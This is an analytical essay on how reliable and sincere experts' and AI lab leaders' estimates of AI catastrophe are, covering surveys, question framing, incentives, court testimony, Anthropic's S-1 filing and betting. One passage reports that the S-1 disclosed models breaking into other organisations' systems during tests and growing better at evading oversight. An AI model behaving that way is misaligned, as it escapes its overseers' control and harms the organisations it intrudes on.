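| **Caused by future AI advances** | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
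| **Caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI** | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| **Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years** | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 49%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.4%. A journalist could truthfully report either number, but would be wrong to write that the typical researcher says 14%.

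Adding a 100-year limit to the question left the median at 5%. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger within that time, or they may have ignored the limit. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends using different wordings to check how robust the answers are. A researcher who gives 5% for the next hundred years should give at least 5% for all time, so the versions support each other.

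The answers were also stable over time. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared two questions, and the median answers were 5% and 10% in both years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the surveys, and researchers' date for an even chance of AI outperforming humans at every task became thirteen years earlier, but their estimates of extinction barely changed. This stability shows that the survey measures something consistently, but the estimates could still be consistently too high or too low.

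Small changes in wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but of automating every *occupation* only by 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. They put the even chance for tasks 17 years away when asked to name the years for given probabilities, but 34 years away when asked to name the probabilities for given years. Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, conclude that even the average answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide to the truth.

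Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the survey took part, so the results could be too high or too low because of who chose to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question.

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In June 2026, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. This broad definition makes their estimates less alarming than they first appear beside Hubinger's 10% within ten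 years.

We can apply a rough version of the wording test to individuals. Christiano does best because he has given different probabilities for takeover, mass death and an irreversibly damaged future, and for one year and for three years. Hinton does worse because he gives about 10–20% for both takeover and extinction, so his figure is not a reliable guide to the difference between them. LeCun has compared the likelihood of doom to that of an asteroid strike and to that of nuclear war, two probabilities that could differ by a factor of a thousand.

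### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute found a much larger effect when it changed the answer format. It first asked 912 American college graduates for percentages, and their median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. It later showed members of the same group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

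The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. In a follow-up, the institute left out the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been trying to say "extremely unlikely" with whatever options they had. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million was a considered estimate.

Examples can also improve a forecast. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the true figure was about 1 in 50,000.

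People have little everyday practice with very small probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that some readers take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Educated people can also choose large numbers to express mild concern. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI and gave a p(doom) of about 15%.

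Nobody has run the same experiment on the tournament's experts or superforecasters, according to Karger. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers would be less affected than the public, because they are used to numbers and because those who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates. Hinton also seems unlikely to switch from 10% to one in a million if the format changed. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which shows he understands how large 10% is.

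The format probably matters more for low figures. Altman's "very low" might become 1% if a reporter asked for a whole percentage, and 1 in 100,000 if the reporter asked for "1 in X". To get a more reliable figure, a researcher could ask him in both formats, some weeks apart, and compare the answers.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Most people round their probabilities. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied a large American survey of older people and found that respondents mostly gave multiples of 5. Public p(doom) figures look rounded too. On the best-known list in December 2026, the only figure between 2% and 98% that wasn't a multiple of 5 was the 12% from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

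A rounded figure stands for a range, and the width of the range depends on how coarsely the speaker rounds.

| Stated figure | Rounded to the nearest 5% | Rounded more coarsely |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 7.5–12.5% | 5–15%, to the nearest 10% |
| **20%** | 17.5–22.5% | 15–25%, to the nearest 10% |
| **25%** | 22.5–27.5% | 12.5–37.5%, to the nearest quarter |

If Amodei was thinking in quarters when he gave 25%, he and someone who said 15% could hold the same belief. Rounding on this scale hardly affects accuracy. A forecaster who believes 12% and says 10% can expect to lose only 0.02², or 0.0004, on the Brier score. But rounding matters a lot near zero, where someone who believes 0.3% has to choose between 0%, which rules out the event, and 1%, which is more than three times their actual estimate.

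The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that some people who answer "50%" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, and don't necessarily think the event is as likely as not. They are more likely to give this answer to an open question, which is what interviewers usually ask, than when they mark a point on a scale.

Irving's 50% probability of doom if someone creates superintelligence might be a "fifty-fifty" of this kind, since he says it reflects his uncertainty. An interviewer could check by asking him for the probability of a narrower event, such as extinction within a year of superintelligence arriving. He would probably say 50% again if he meant "I don't know", but would give a lower number if the 50% was a real estimate.

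People can also use other round numbers in place of words. Rethink Priorities found that the most common answer among Americans asked about extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, although the median was around 15%. Many of those who said 1% probably meant "very unlikely" and had not ruled out 0.01%. Similarly, people may choose 10% for a danger they consider unlikely but much too big to ignore.

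### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Doubts like these led two computer scientists at Princeton to argue that governments should not use the figures at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, have no objection to academics or companies making such forecasts. Their argument about governments runs roughly as follows:

1. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of a probability that it cannot justify to them.
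2. To justify a probability, a forecaster needs similar past events, a reliable model, or a record of good judgment on comparable questions.
3. No past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI.
4. Nobody has a reliable model of how likely it is.
5. Nobody has a record that shows skill at forecasting this kind of event.
6. Governments should therefore not restrict AI because of these probabilities.

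Past events are mostly no help in testing whether these figures are calibrated. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from any of these whether developers will lose control of a superintelligent system. Counting the people AI has killed so far would not help either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on those deaths would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but that trend would describe today's AI.

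Scientists can model the risk from asteroids reliably. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Physicists can calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No equivalent model exists for AI. Bengio's formula combines several estimates, but each is still a guess, and he has published only some of the ones he used.

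Without past events or a model to work from, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments vary widely. In the tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in.

As part of their argument about track records, they compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who also knows it but never says less than 1%. They calculate that detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts with the *logarithmic score*, which penalizes forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever discover that a forecaster overestimates rare events.

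This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because their two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about fairly likely events. A researcher could test for the same fault by asking only about rare events. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99^300), so the overestimate would start to show. The test could not show whether the same person also overestimates the risk of extinction from AI, so the lack of similar events is the stronger objection.

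Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and a high p(doom) can show commitment to the safety community. Logarithmic scoring may also raise estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. This gives uncertain forecasters a reason to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI.

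This makes their essay poor support for a low p(doom). Someone who says 0.01% also has no similar past events, model or relevant record to base the figure on. The essay is about who has to justify themselves to the public, and a reader could accept all of it and still privately think catastrophe is 30% likely.

In the 2025 results, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on the AI questions. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that anyone who did use the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters'. They based this advice on earlier research, which had found that experts forecast less well.

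### Gold's objection to publishing a number

Six days after Hubinger's post, the software engineer Jake Gold made a shorter version of the case in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He complains that when the head of a safety team says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate backed by evidence. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but Hubinger had no extinctions to study and had left college only in 2019. Gold thinks AI is dangerous and wants people to keep warning about it, but without probabilities.

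Gold is right that many people misunderstand the number, but Hubinger's short career is weak evidence against it, because researchers with more experience disagree with each other about the risk. Hinton, who has studied neural networks for decades, called the same figure "not unreasonable", while LeCun, who has nearly as much experience, thinks the risk is tiny.

Leaving out the number would also make the warning harder to understand. If Hubinger had written only that AI poses a serious risk of killing everyone, some readers would have imagined one chance in a thousand and others an even chance. He could have avoided much of the confusion by adding that the figure was his personal judgment and wasn't based on data or a model.

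### Whether governments can do without a probability

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid estimating the risk. A minister who decides not to restrict AI because nobody knows the probability is still acting as if it were too low to justify restrictions. Karger makes a similar point about congressional hearings, where people assume the risk is large enough to matter but seldom give a figure others could challenge.

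Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They also say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their idea of an optimistic figure at around 0.015%.

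They propose choosing policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This works well for measures such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, which are worth having anyway. It can't settle whether to pause the development of superintelligence, because a pause would be very costly if the risk is negligible but might save everyone if it is high. The same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high.

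Karger suggests a way to use figures that nobody fully trusts. A government can work out what it would do if the risk were 0.3%, as the superforecasters think, and what it would do if the risk were 3%, as the experts think. If it would do the same thing in both cases, it doesn't need to decide who is right. Otherwise, officials at least know that their decision depends on a number they can't check.

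Numbers also make it possible to hold people to account. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that forecasts let others see who is consistently right about AI progress. Hickman helped write the tournament paper and worked for Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in forecasting. Her argument works for forecasts about AI progress over the next few years, where a record can build up, but not for a p(doom) with no definition or time horizon, which nobody could prove wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and treats even subjective estimates as important inputs for policy.

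Careful elicitation should also produce better figures than a question on stage. In the tournament, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than the typical individual's. But Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts make some enormous errors, and that with such errors the average may not stabilize as more forecasts are added. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, as the forecasts of AI's mathematical ability showed.

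So far, the evidence for careful elicitation comes from questions about the next few years. Karger's institute has begun testing how best to ask about unlikely events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. Early results suggest that some methods produce more accurate answers than others. If further testing confirms this, researchers could use the best method to ask Amodei, Hinton and LeCun about extinction, although they would still have to assume that a method tested on events like lightning deaths also works for questions about AI.

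## Testing whether the figures are sincere

Better elicitation can't help if people don't say what they believe. Nobody can observe Amodei's or LeCun's beliefs directly, so the evidence has to come from things they would probably have said or done differently if they believed something else.

Suppose a chief executive puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and a reader thinks it equally likely that the executive means it or privately believes 2%. A former colleague then reports that the executive often sounds frightened in private. If such a report is four times as likely when the executive is sincere, the odds of sincerity rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The best evidence is therefore something an insincere speaker would be unlikely to say or do, such as privately repeating the public estimate or giving a warning that costs the speaker money. A motive is weaker evidence,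 because the same person may have one motive to overstate the risk and another to understate it.

### The charge that fear is marketing

In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, accused large technology companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction. Business Insider reported that LeCun sided with him. Critics have since suggested several ways a lab might profit from fear of AI.

One reason lab leaders might overstate the risk is publicity, because warning that a product could destroy the world implies that it is powerful. The linguist Emily Bender called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender also thinks the warnings distract people from harm that AI companies are already doing to workers and the environment.

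Another possible motive for overstating the risk is to encourage regulation. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a safety licence costing $50 million a year would equal less than seven hours' revenue at that rate. The same licence could bankrupt a start-up. A large lab might therefore welcome strict rules because they would keep smaller competitors out.

In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the warnings to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight they don't intend to have. But he also said that most of the people making the warnings "mean well".

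David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the claim that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to openparliament.ca. His argument shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but not that they state it accurately, since a company could take an old and sincere worry and double the probability.

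### Why high figures can also hurt a lab

An AI company's chief executive who says there is a 25% chance of disaster may put off a hospital choosing a supplier. Investors may worry that governments will shut the business down, and if a model causes serious harm, the victims' lawyers can quote the executive's warning in court.

A lab leader has more to lose from stating a high risk when the company plans to sell shares to the public. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that marketers once used talk of extinction to set a lab apart, but now treat it as a liability and want the lab to sound like a reliable supplier. If so, a lab leader in 2026 had a stronger reason to understate the risk than one in 2023.

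Hubinger's September 2026 post shows that incentives are a poor test of whether a figure is sincere. Some readers called the post a gaffe, as Axios reported, and thought it would hurt Anthropic's planned share sale. Others called it fear marketing and thought it would help. Either view could explain why an employee might post it, but neither shows whether Hubinger believes his figure.

Charitable pledges also complicate the money motive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged a large part of their shares to charity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The pledges reduce what some people stand to gain from a higher share price, but the remaining shares could still make them extremely rich, and people also want to win for reasons other than money.

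Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, complains about Hinton's estimate. If fear sold AI, we might expect him and everyone else who sells it to spread fear. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, told Lex Fridman that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", as Axios reported in 2025. He gave no number, but the remark is hard to explain as marketing, because Google earned most of its money from advertising and had little need to frighten anyone.

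### The same test for academics

Professors have incentives too, and these also point both ways.

| Person | Reason to overstate the risk | Reason to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei and Altman** | Their models sound more powerful; new rules may favour large companies | Customers and investors may leave; victims may quote them in court |
| **Hinton** | Warning people is now his main public role | His own research helped create the danger |
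| **Bengio** | LawZero's donors pay for work on the danger | Donors also want to hear that LawZero's method will work |
| **LeCun** | AMI Labs offers an alternative to language models, so he could gain by calling them dangerous | Fear of AI in general could put off his own investors |

LeCun's warning about the "vested interest" of chief executives could also apply to him, now that he has his own company. But according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), he told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me" about jobs, and to ask economists instead. He also thought the risk was tiny when he worked for Meta, which was investing heavily in language models, and he still thinks so now that he runs a company betting against them. This consistency despite changed incentives is mild evidence that he is sincere.

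In 2023, Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat. Giving up a senior job would normally be good evidence of sincerity, because most people wouldn't do it for a belief they didn't hold. But Hinton later said in TMTPost's interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that he had always planned to retire at 75, his age when he left. He had also sold his company, DNNresearch, to Google ten years earlier. He therefore gave up much less by resigning than it seemed. Leaving still freed him from having to consider his employer's interests, so his statements since 2023 deserve somewhat more trust than they would if he had stayed.

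### What colleagues report

In his resignation post, Coxon denied that the fear of AI catastrophe was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". Samuel Marks added that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios quoted both of them.

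If Coxon is right, the public figures from lab leaders are more likely to be too low than too high. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a good position to know, and he no longer had a job to protect. But he was also trying to persuade other researchers to act, and he named no executive and quoted no private remark. "Fear" also doesn't imply a particular probability, since even a 3% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to be afraid.

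His claim may also fit Anthropic better than OpenAI. Nolan reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, whereas OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That makes his testimony more useful for judging Amodei's 25% than Altman's "very low".

Marks still worked at Anthropic when he posted, and his remark could have lowered the company's value. People seldom make statements that hurt their own interests if they know them to be false. His observation about seniority has two plausible explanations. Senior staff may know more, for example because they see results from unreleased models. Or worried people may have founded the company and hired others later, so that the longest-serving employees were the most worried from the start. Either explanation would suggest that the leaders are sincere, but only the first would make seniority a reason to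 think the risk is high.

Marks was generalizing, and the co-founder Benjamin Mann, with his range of 0–10%, doesn't seem to fit.

Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). His agreement adds only a little evidence, because Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked at the same company and had probably heard some of the same conversations. The size of the post's audience, more than 100 million, is not evidence that the account is accurate. Lichtenberg points out that people can find a claim more plausible simply because they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

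What leaders tell their own employees may also be insincere. Many of the best AI researchers want to work somewhere that takes safety seriously, so a leader could sound worried to recruit and keep them. Messages between the leaders themselves would be better evidence.

### Emails, a journal and testimony under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of those messages public. On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That November he proposed that the organization's bylaws require board consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

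When Altman emailed Musk in 2015, he was writing privately and had no AI product to advertise. The emails are therefore good evidence that both men took the danger seriously, or at least that they did not make it up for customers. But Altman was asking for help from Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI, so Altman had a reason to sound afraid too.

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed his co-founders about the danger. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, publishing all their research could help "someone unscrupulous" build unsafe AI. He thought they should become less open as they got closer to succeeding, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Sutskever was apparently sincere about the danger in private while planning to keep up a public policy of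 openness partly because it attracted staff, so a company can be sincere about one thing and strategic about another.

In one of these emails, from February 2016, Musk wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. He was forecasting a rival's success, so readers could misuse the number by treating it as a probability of catastrophe.

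The private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, provides the clearest example of a public statement that may not have matched a private one. According to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*, Brockman wrote about hoping to make $1 billion and called the nonprofit mission "a lie". OpenAI has published its own account of the journal passages that Musk quoted. The entries are a reason not to assume that OpenAI's public statements are always candid, but they concern the company's structure and Brockman's ambitions, and don't reveal what he thought about extinction.

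At the trial in April 2026, Musk told the jury under oath that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). An oath should make lying riskier, but it makes little difference to a claim about what "could" happen, because Musk would have been lying only if he thought extinction impossible. The oath would have mattered more if a lawyer had asked him for a probability and then asked whether he had ever given anyone a different one.

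Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want to hear such questions. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that she told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and observed that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not address how likely extinction is or who sincerely fears it.

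Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also testified, as an expert witness for Musk at $5,000 an hour. He told the court that the race between companies was itself a threat to humanity. The fee can't explain his opinion, because he had been warning about advanced AI for years before the trial, but it is relevant to anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because he profits from AI.

### Earlier statements and other audiences

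Statements people made before they had anything to sell are especially useful. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In July 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares, he called the chance that AI wipes out humanity "very low".

His fear seems to have faded once he had a stake in the business. If his warnings were marketing, they should have become more alarming once he had a product to promote. His incentives could have led him to understate the risk, either on purpose or because they made reassuring arguments easier to believe.

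The two statements don't conflict, though, because the first is only a ranking. Altman may also have changed his mind for good reasons. In 2015 nobody had seen a language model that could follow instructions in plain English, and in 2026 he said that development had so far gone better than people expected. To show that he was insincere in 2026, we would need a private statement from around that time giving a much higher estimate.

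Amodei's figure has changed less, staying nearly the same since 2023 while Anthropic's value has risen to about $900 billion before its latest investment. If he had chosen the figure to suit the company, we might expect it to change with the company's needs, and especially to fall before a share sale. Its stability is some evidence of sincerity, but people can also repeat an insincere claim consistently, and lowering the number would have attracted unwelcome headlines.

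His wording varies with the audience. According to Axios, he wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* to jar people and provoke a public debate. Yet the essay contains no probability of catastrophe, and its language is milder than his answer on stage a few months earlier. If he had wanted to frighten people by any available means, he would surely have included the 25%.

The company's official language is milder still. Hubinger had just written about the death of all humans, while the Anthropic spokesperson who commented after Coxon resigned spoke of "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). This fits Coxon's claim that people at the labs soften their wording for the press, though a spokesperson also has to represent employees who disagree with Hubinger.

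Hinton is the clearest example of an academic who softens his figure. He usually gives 10–20%, although by his own reasoning he would put the risk above 50%. He has openly explained why he gives the lower figure, so it isn't deceptive.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *S-1*, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The State of AI had pointed out in advance that this would be a better test of sincerity than an interview, because a company's officers and directors sign the S-1 and investors can sue if it misleads them, while a chief executive risks very little by talking about extinction on a podcast.

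Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not take appropriate precautions. The full passage appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| | Amodei on stage, 2025 | Anthropic's S-1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 25% | None in the passage; the risk "could" arise |
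| **Whose view** | His own | Concerns that people have raised |
| **Condition** | None stated | If developers lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security |
| **Cost of a false statement** | Embarrassment | Possible lawsuits from investors |

The two statements are compatible, because the passage in the S-1 commits the directors only to the claim that some people are worried. It would be true whether every director put the risk at 25% or every director put it at 0.01% and knew that Hubinger disagreed.

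A company may have to compensate shareholders if it leaves out an important risk that later happens, but it usually faces no penalty for listing an unlikely one. Lawyers therefore include almost everything they can think of. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, notes that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

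Even so, Anthropic's list is unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with about 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Some of the warnings are also more specific than legal caution would require. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and that its models were getting better at evading oversight. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that was only pretending to believe in the danger would have little reason to give investors such details.

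Unlike the headlines about doom, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally and tries to sound like a normal company. He assumes that the leaders' real estimates are high, which is the point in question. If they are, the filing is another case of understatement, since it gives investors a milder account than Amodei gave in his interview.

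### Would someone who believed 25% keep building?

LeCun has used Amodei's conduct to question his honesty. While still at Meta, he called Amodei a "doomer" who nevertheless "keeps working on 'AGI'", and offered two explanations. Either Amodei was intellectually dishonest or morally corrupt, or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought that only he could be trusted with AI, according to The Decoder. The argument that Amodei's figure is insincere needs several premises:

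1. Amodei says there is a 25% chance that AI goes disastrously wrong.
2. Anthropic's work makes a disaster more likely.
3. Amodei knows this.
4. A decent person who believed in a 25% risk of disaster would not knowingly make it more likely.
5. Amodei is a decent person.
6. He keeps building AI.
7. He therefore does not believe the 25%.

LeCun's mention of moral corruption shows why the fifth premise matters. Someone greedy enough could believe the 25% figure and carry on anyway. People have sold cigarettes for decades knowing that smoking harms their customers, so harmful conduct alone doesn't prove that someone disbelieves the risk.

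Amodei's defenders usually reject the second premise. They say that if Anthropic closed, its rivals would build the same technology less carefully. Suppose Amodei thinks the risk is 25% with Anthropic in the race and 28% without it. By his own estimate, he would then reduce the risk by staying, even though he sincerely thinks 25% is far too high. His comparison of Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals is a version of this reply.

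The conduct test is also weak because Amodei's decision depends on the difference between the risk with Anthropic and the risk without it, not on how high either is. He should keep building if he thinks the risk is 1% with Anthropic and 2% without it, but stop if he thinks it is 25% with Anthropic and 22% without it. If he keeps building, we can infer at most that he either thinks Anthropic lowers the risk or doesn't much care about it.

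One serious objection to the reply is that every competitor can use it. If five companies each stay in the race because they think the other four are less careful, at least four of them are wrong. Another objection is that the race gains competitors this way. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Musk told the court that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. Amodei then left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Each of them could believe that his own company was the careful one, but each also added a competitor, and Amodei now blames competition for the danger.

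Anthropic may also speed up the race. Hubinger's main fear is AI that improves itself, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to build it because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Taking the same dangerous step as its rivals would leave Anthropic less room to be safer than they are.

Finally, Amodei could instead campaign for everyone to stop. Anthropic's answer is that a pause would be hard to enforce, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever cheated could take the lead (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*). This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain why a company shouldn't try to make a pause work. Some of Anthropic's co-founders, along with more than 1,000 other people at AI companies, did sign a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately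 slowing AI development, though signing was a much smaller sacrifice for them than slowing down alone would be.

These objections may show that Amodei is wrong to keep building, but not that he is lying about the risk, because people often sincerely believe convenient arguments. Krueger gave the MPs a possible explanation for why the chief executives warn about AI and still build it. He thinks they are scared of what they are about to build and would like someone to stop the race, but don't generally believe that anyone can.

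Academics have used the same excuse. In 2023 Hinton said of his life's work, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," in a New York Times interview quoted by Neuron Makers' *The Warning*. He called it "the normal excuse", which suggests he didn't find it very convincing. Bengio's conduct fits his warnings better, since he has moved his research to a design he hopes will be safe. LeCun is building AI that can plan, as we would expect from someone who thinks the risk is tiny. But if building AI doesn't disprove Amodei's 25%, it doesn't confirm LeCun's low estimate either.

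Leaving a lab is better evidence of sincerity than staying, because people who leave give up pay and influence. By mid-2025 Axios had counted at least ten people who quit the largest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. This is good evidence that they meant what they said, but weak evidence about the colleagues who stayed.

### Why ordinary bets don't work

Economists often test sincerity by asking people to bet. Scoring rules such as the Brier score work in a similar way, because a forecaster who wants a low score should always state their true belief. If someone believes that an event has probability p and states q, their expected Brier score is:

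p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

This is lowest when q equals p. But the first term applies only if the event happens, and after human extinction nobody would be left to calculate it. So only the second term can penalize a forecaster, and it is lowest when q is zero. The table shows the expected scores of someone who believes extinction has a 25% probability.

| Stated probability | Ordinary event | Extinction |
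|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0.19 | 0.047 |
| **10%** | 0.21 | 0.0075 |
| **0%** | 0.25 | 0 |

A prize for accurate forecasts rewards honesty about ordinary events, but it would reward dishonesty about extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, so the best strategy is to say 0% whatever you believe.

A normal bet has the same flaw, because someone who bets on extinction can lose the stake but never collect the winnings. Refusing such a bet is sensible however likely someone thinks extinction is, so we can't use a refusal to judge whether their stated probability is sincere.

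In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to solve this by having the sceptic pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This arrangement lets Yudkowsky use the money before the predicted disaster.

If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% probability of doom, because he gains $100 for certain and then has an even chance of owing $200. Interest makes the bet less revealing. Someone who could earn 2% a year above inflation would turn the $100 into about $129 over the thirteen years, and would break even at about 35%. At 5.5%, the $100 would grow to about $200, and they could accept the bet without believing in doom at all. The bet is in effect a loan, and people commonly borrow at higher rates than that.

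The stakes were also tiny, and both men gained some publicity. Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his. He joked that he was trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning public bets, since Caplan could win this one only if the world survived. Larger stakes would be more informative, but Caplan would then have to worry about whether Yudkowsky could repay him in 2030.

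Prepaid bets are better at testing extreme beliefs than moderate ones. A person who thinks they may not be alive to repay a loan should accept a higher interest rate. If they put the probability of extinction within ten years at p, the extra yearly rate worth paying on a ten-year loan is roughly:

(1 ÷ (1 − p))^(1/10) − 1

| Extinction within ten years | Extra interest worth paying each year |
|---|---|
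| **0.01%** | 0.001% |
| **10%** | 1.1% |
| **25%** | 2.9% |
| **95%** | 35% |

Someone who sincerely believed in a 95% chance of catastrophe should borrow as much as possible at almost any normal interest rate, so refusing to borrow would cast doubt on their sincerity unless they had no use for the money. But Hubinger's 10% would justify paying only about one percentage point more in interest than LeCun would. Ordinary differences in wealth, patience and dislike of debt outweigh that, so even complete mortgage records would not show whether either man believes what he says.
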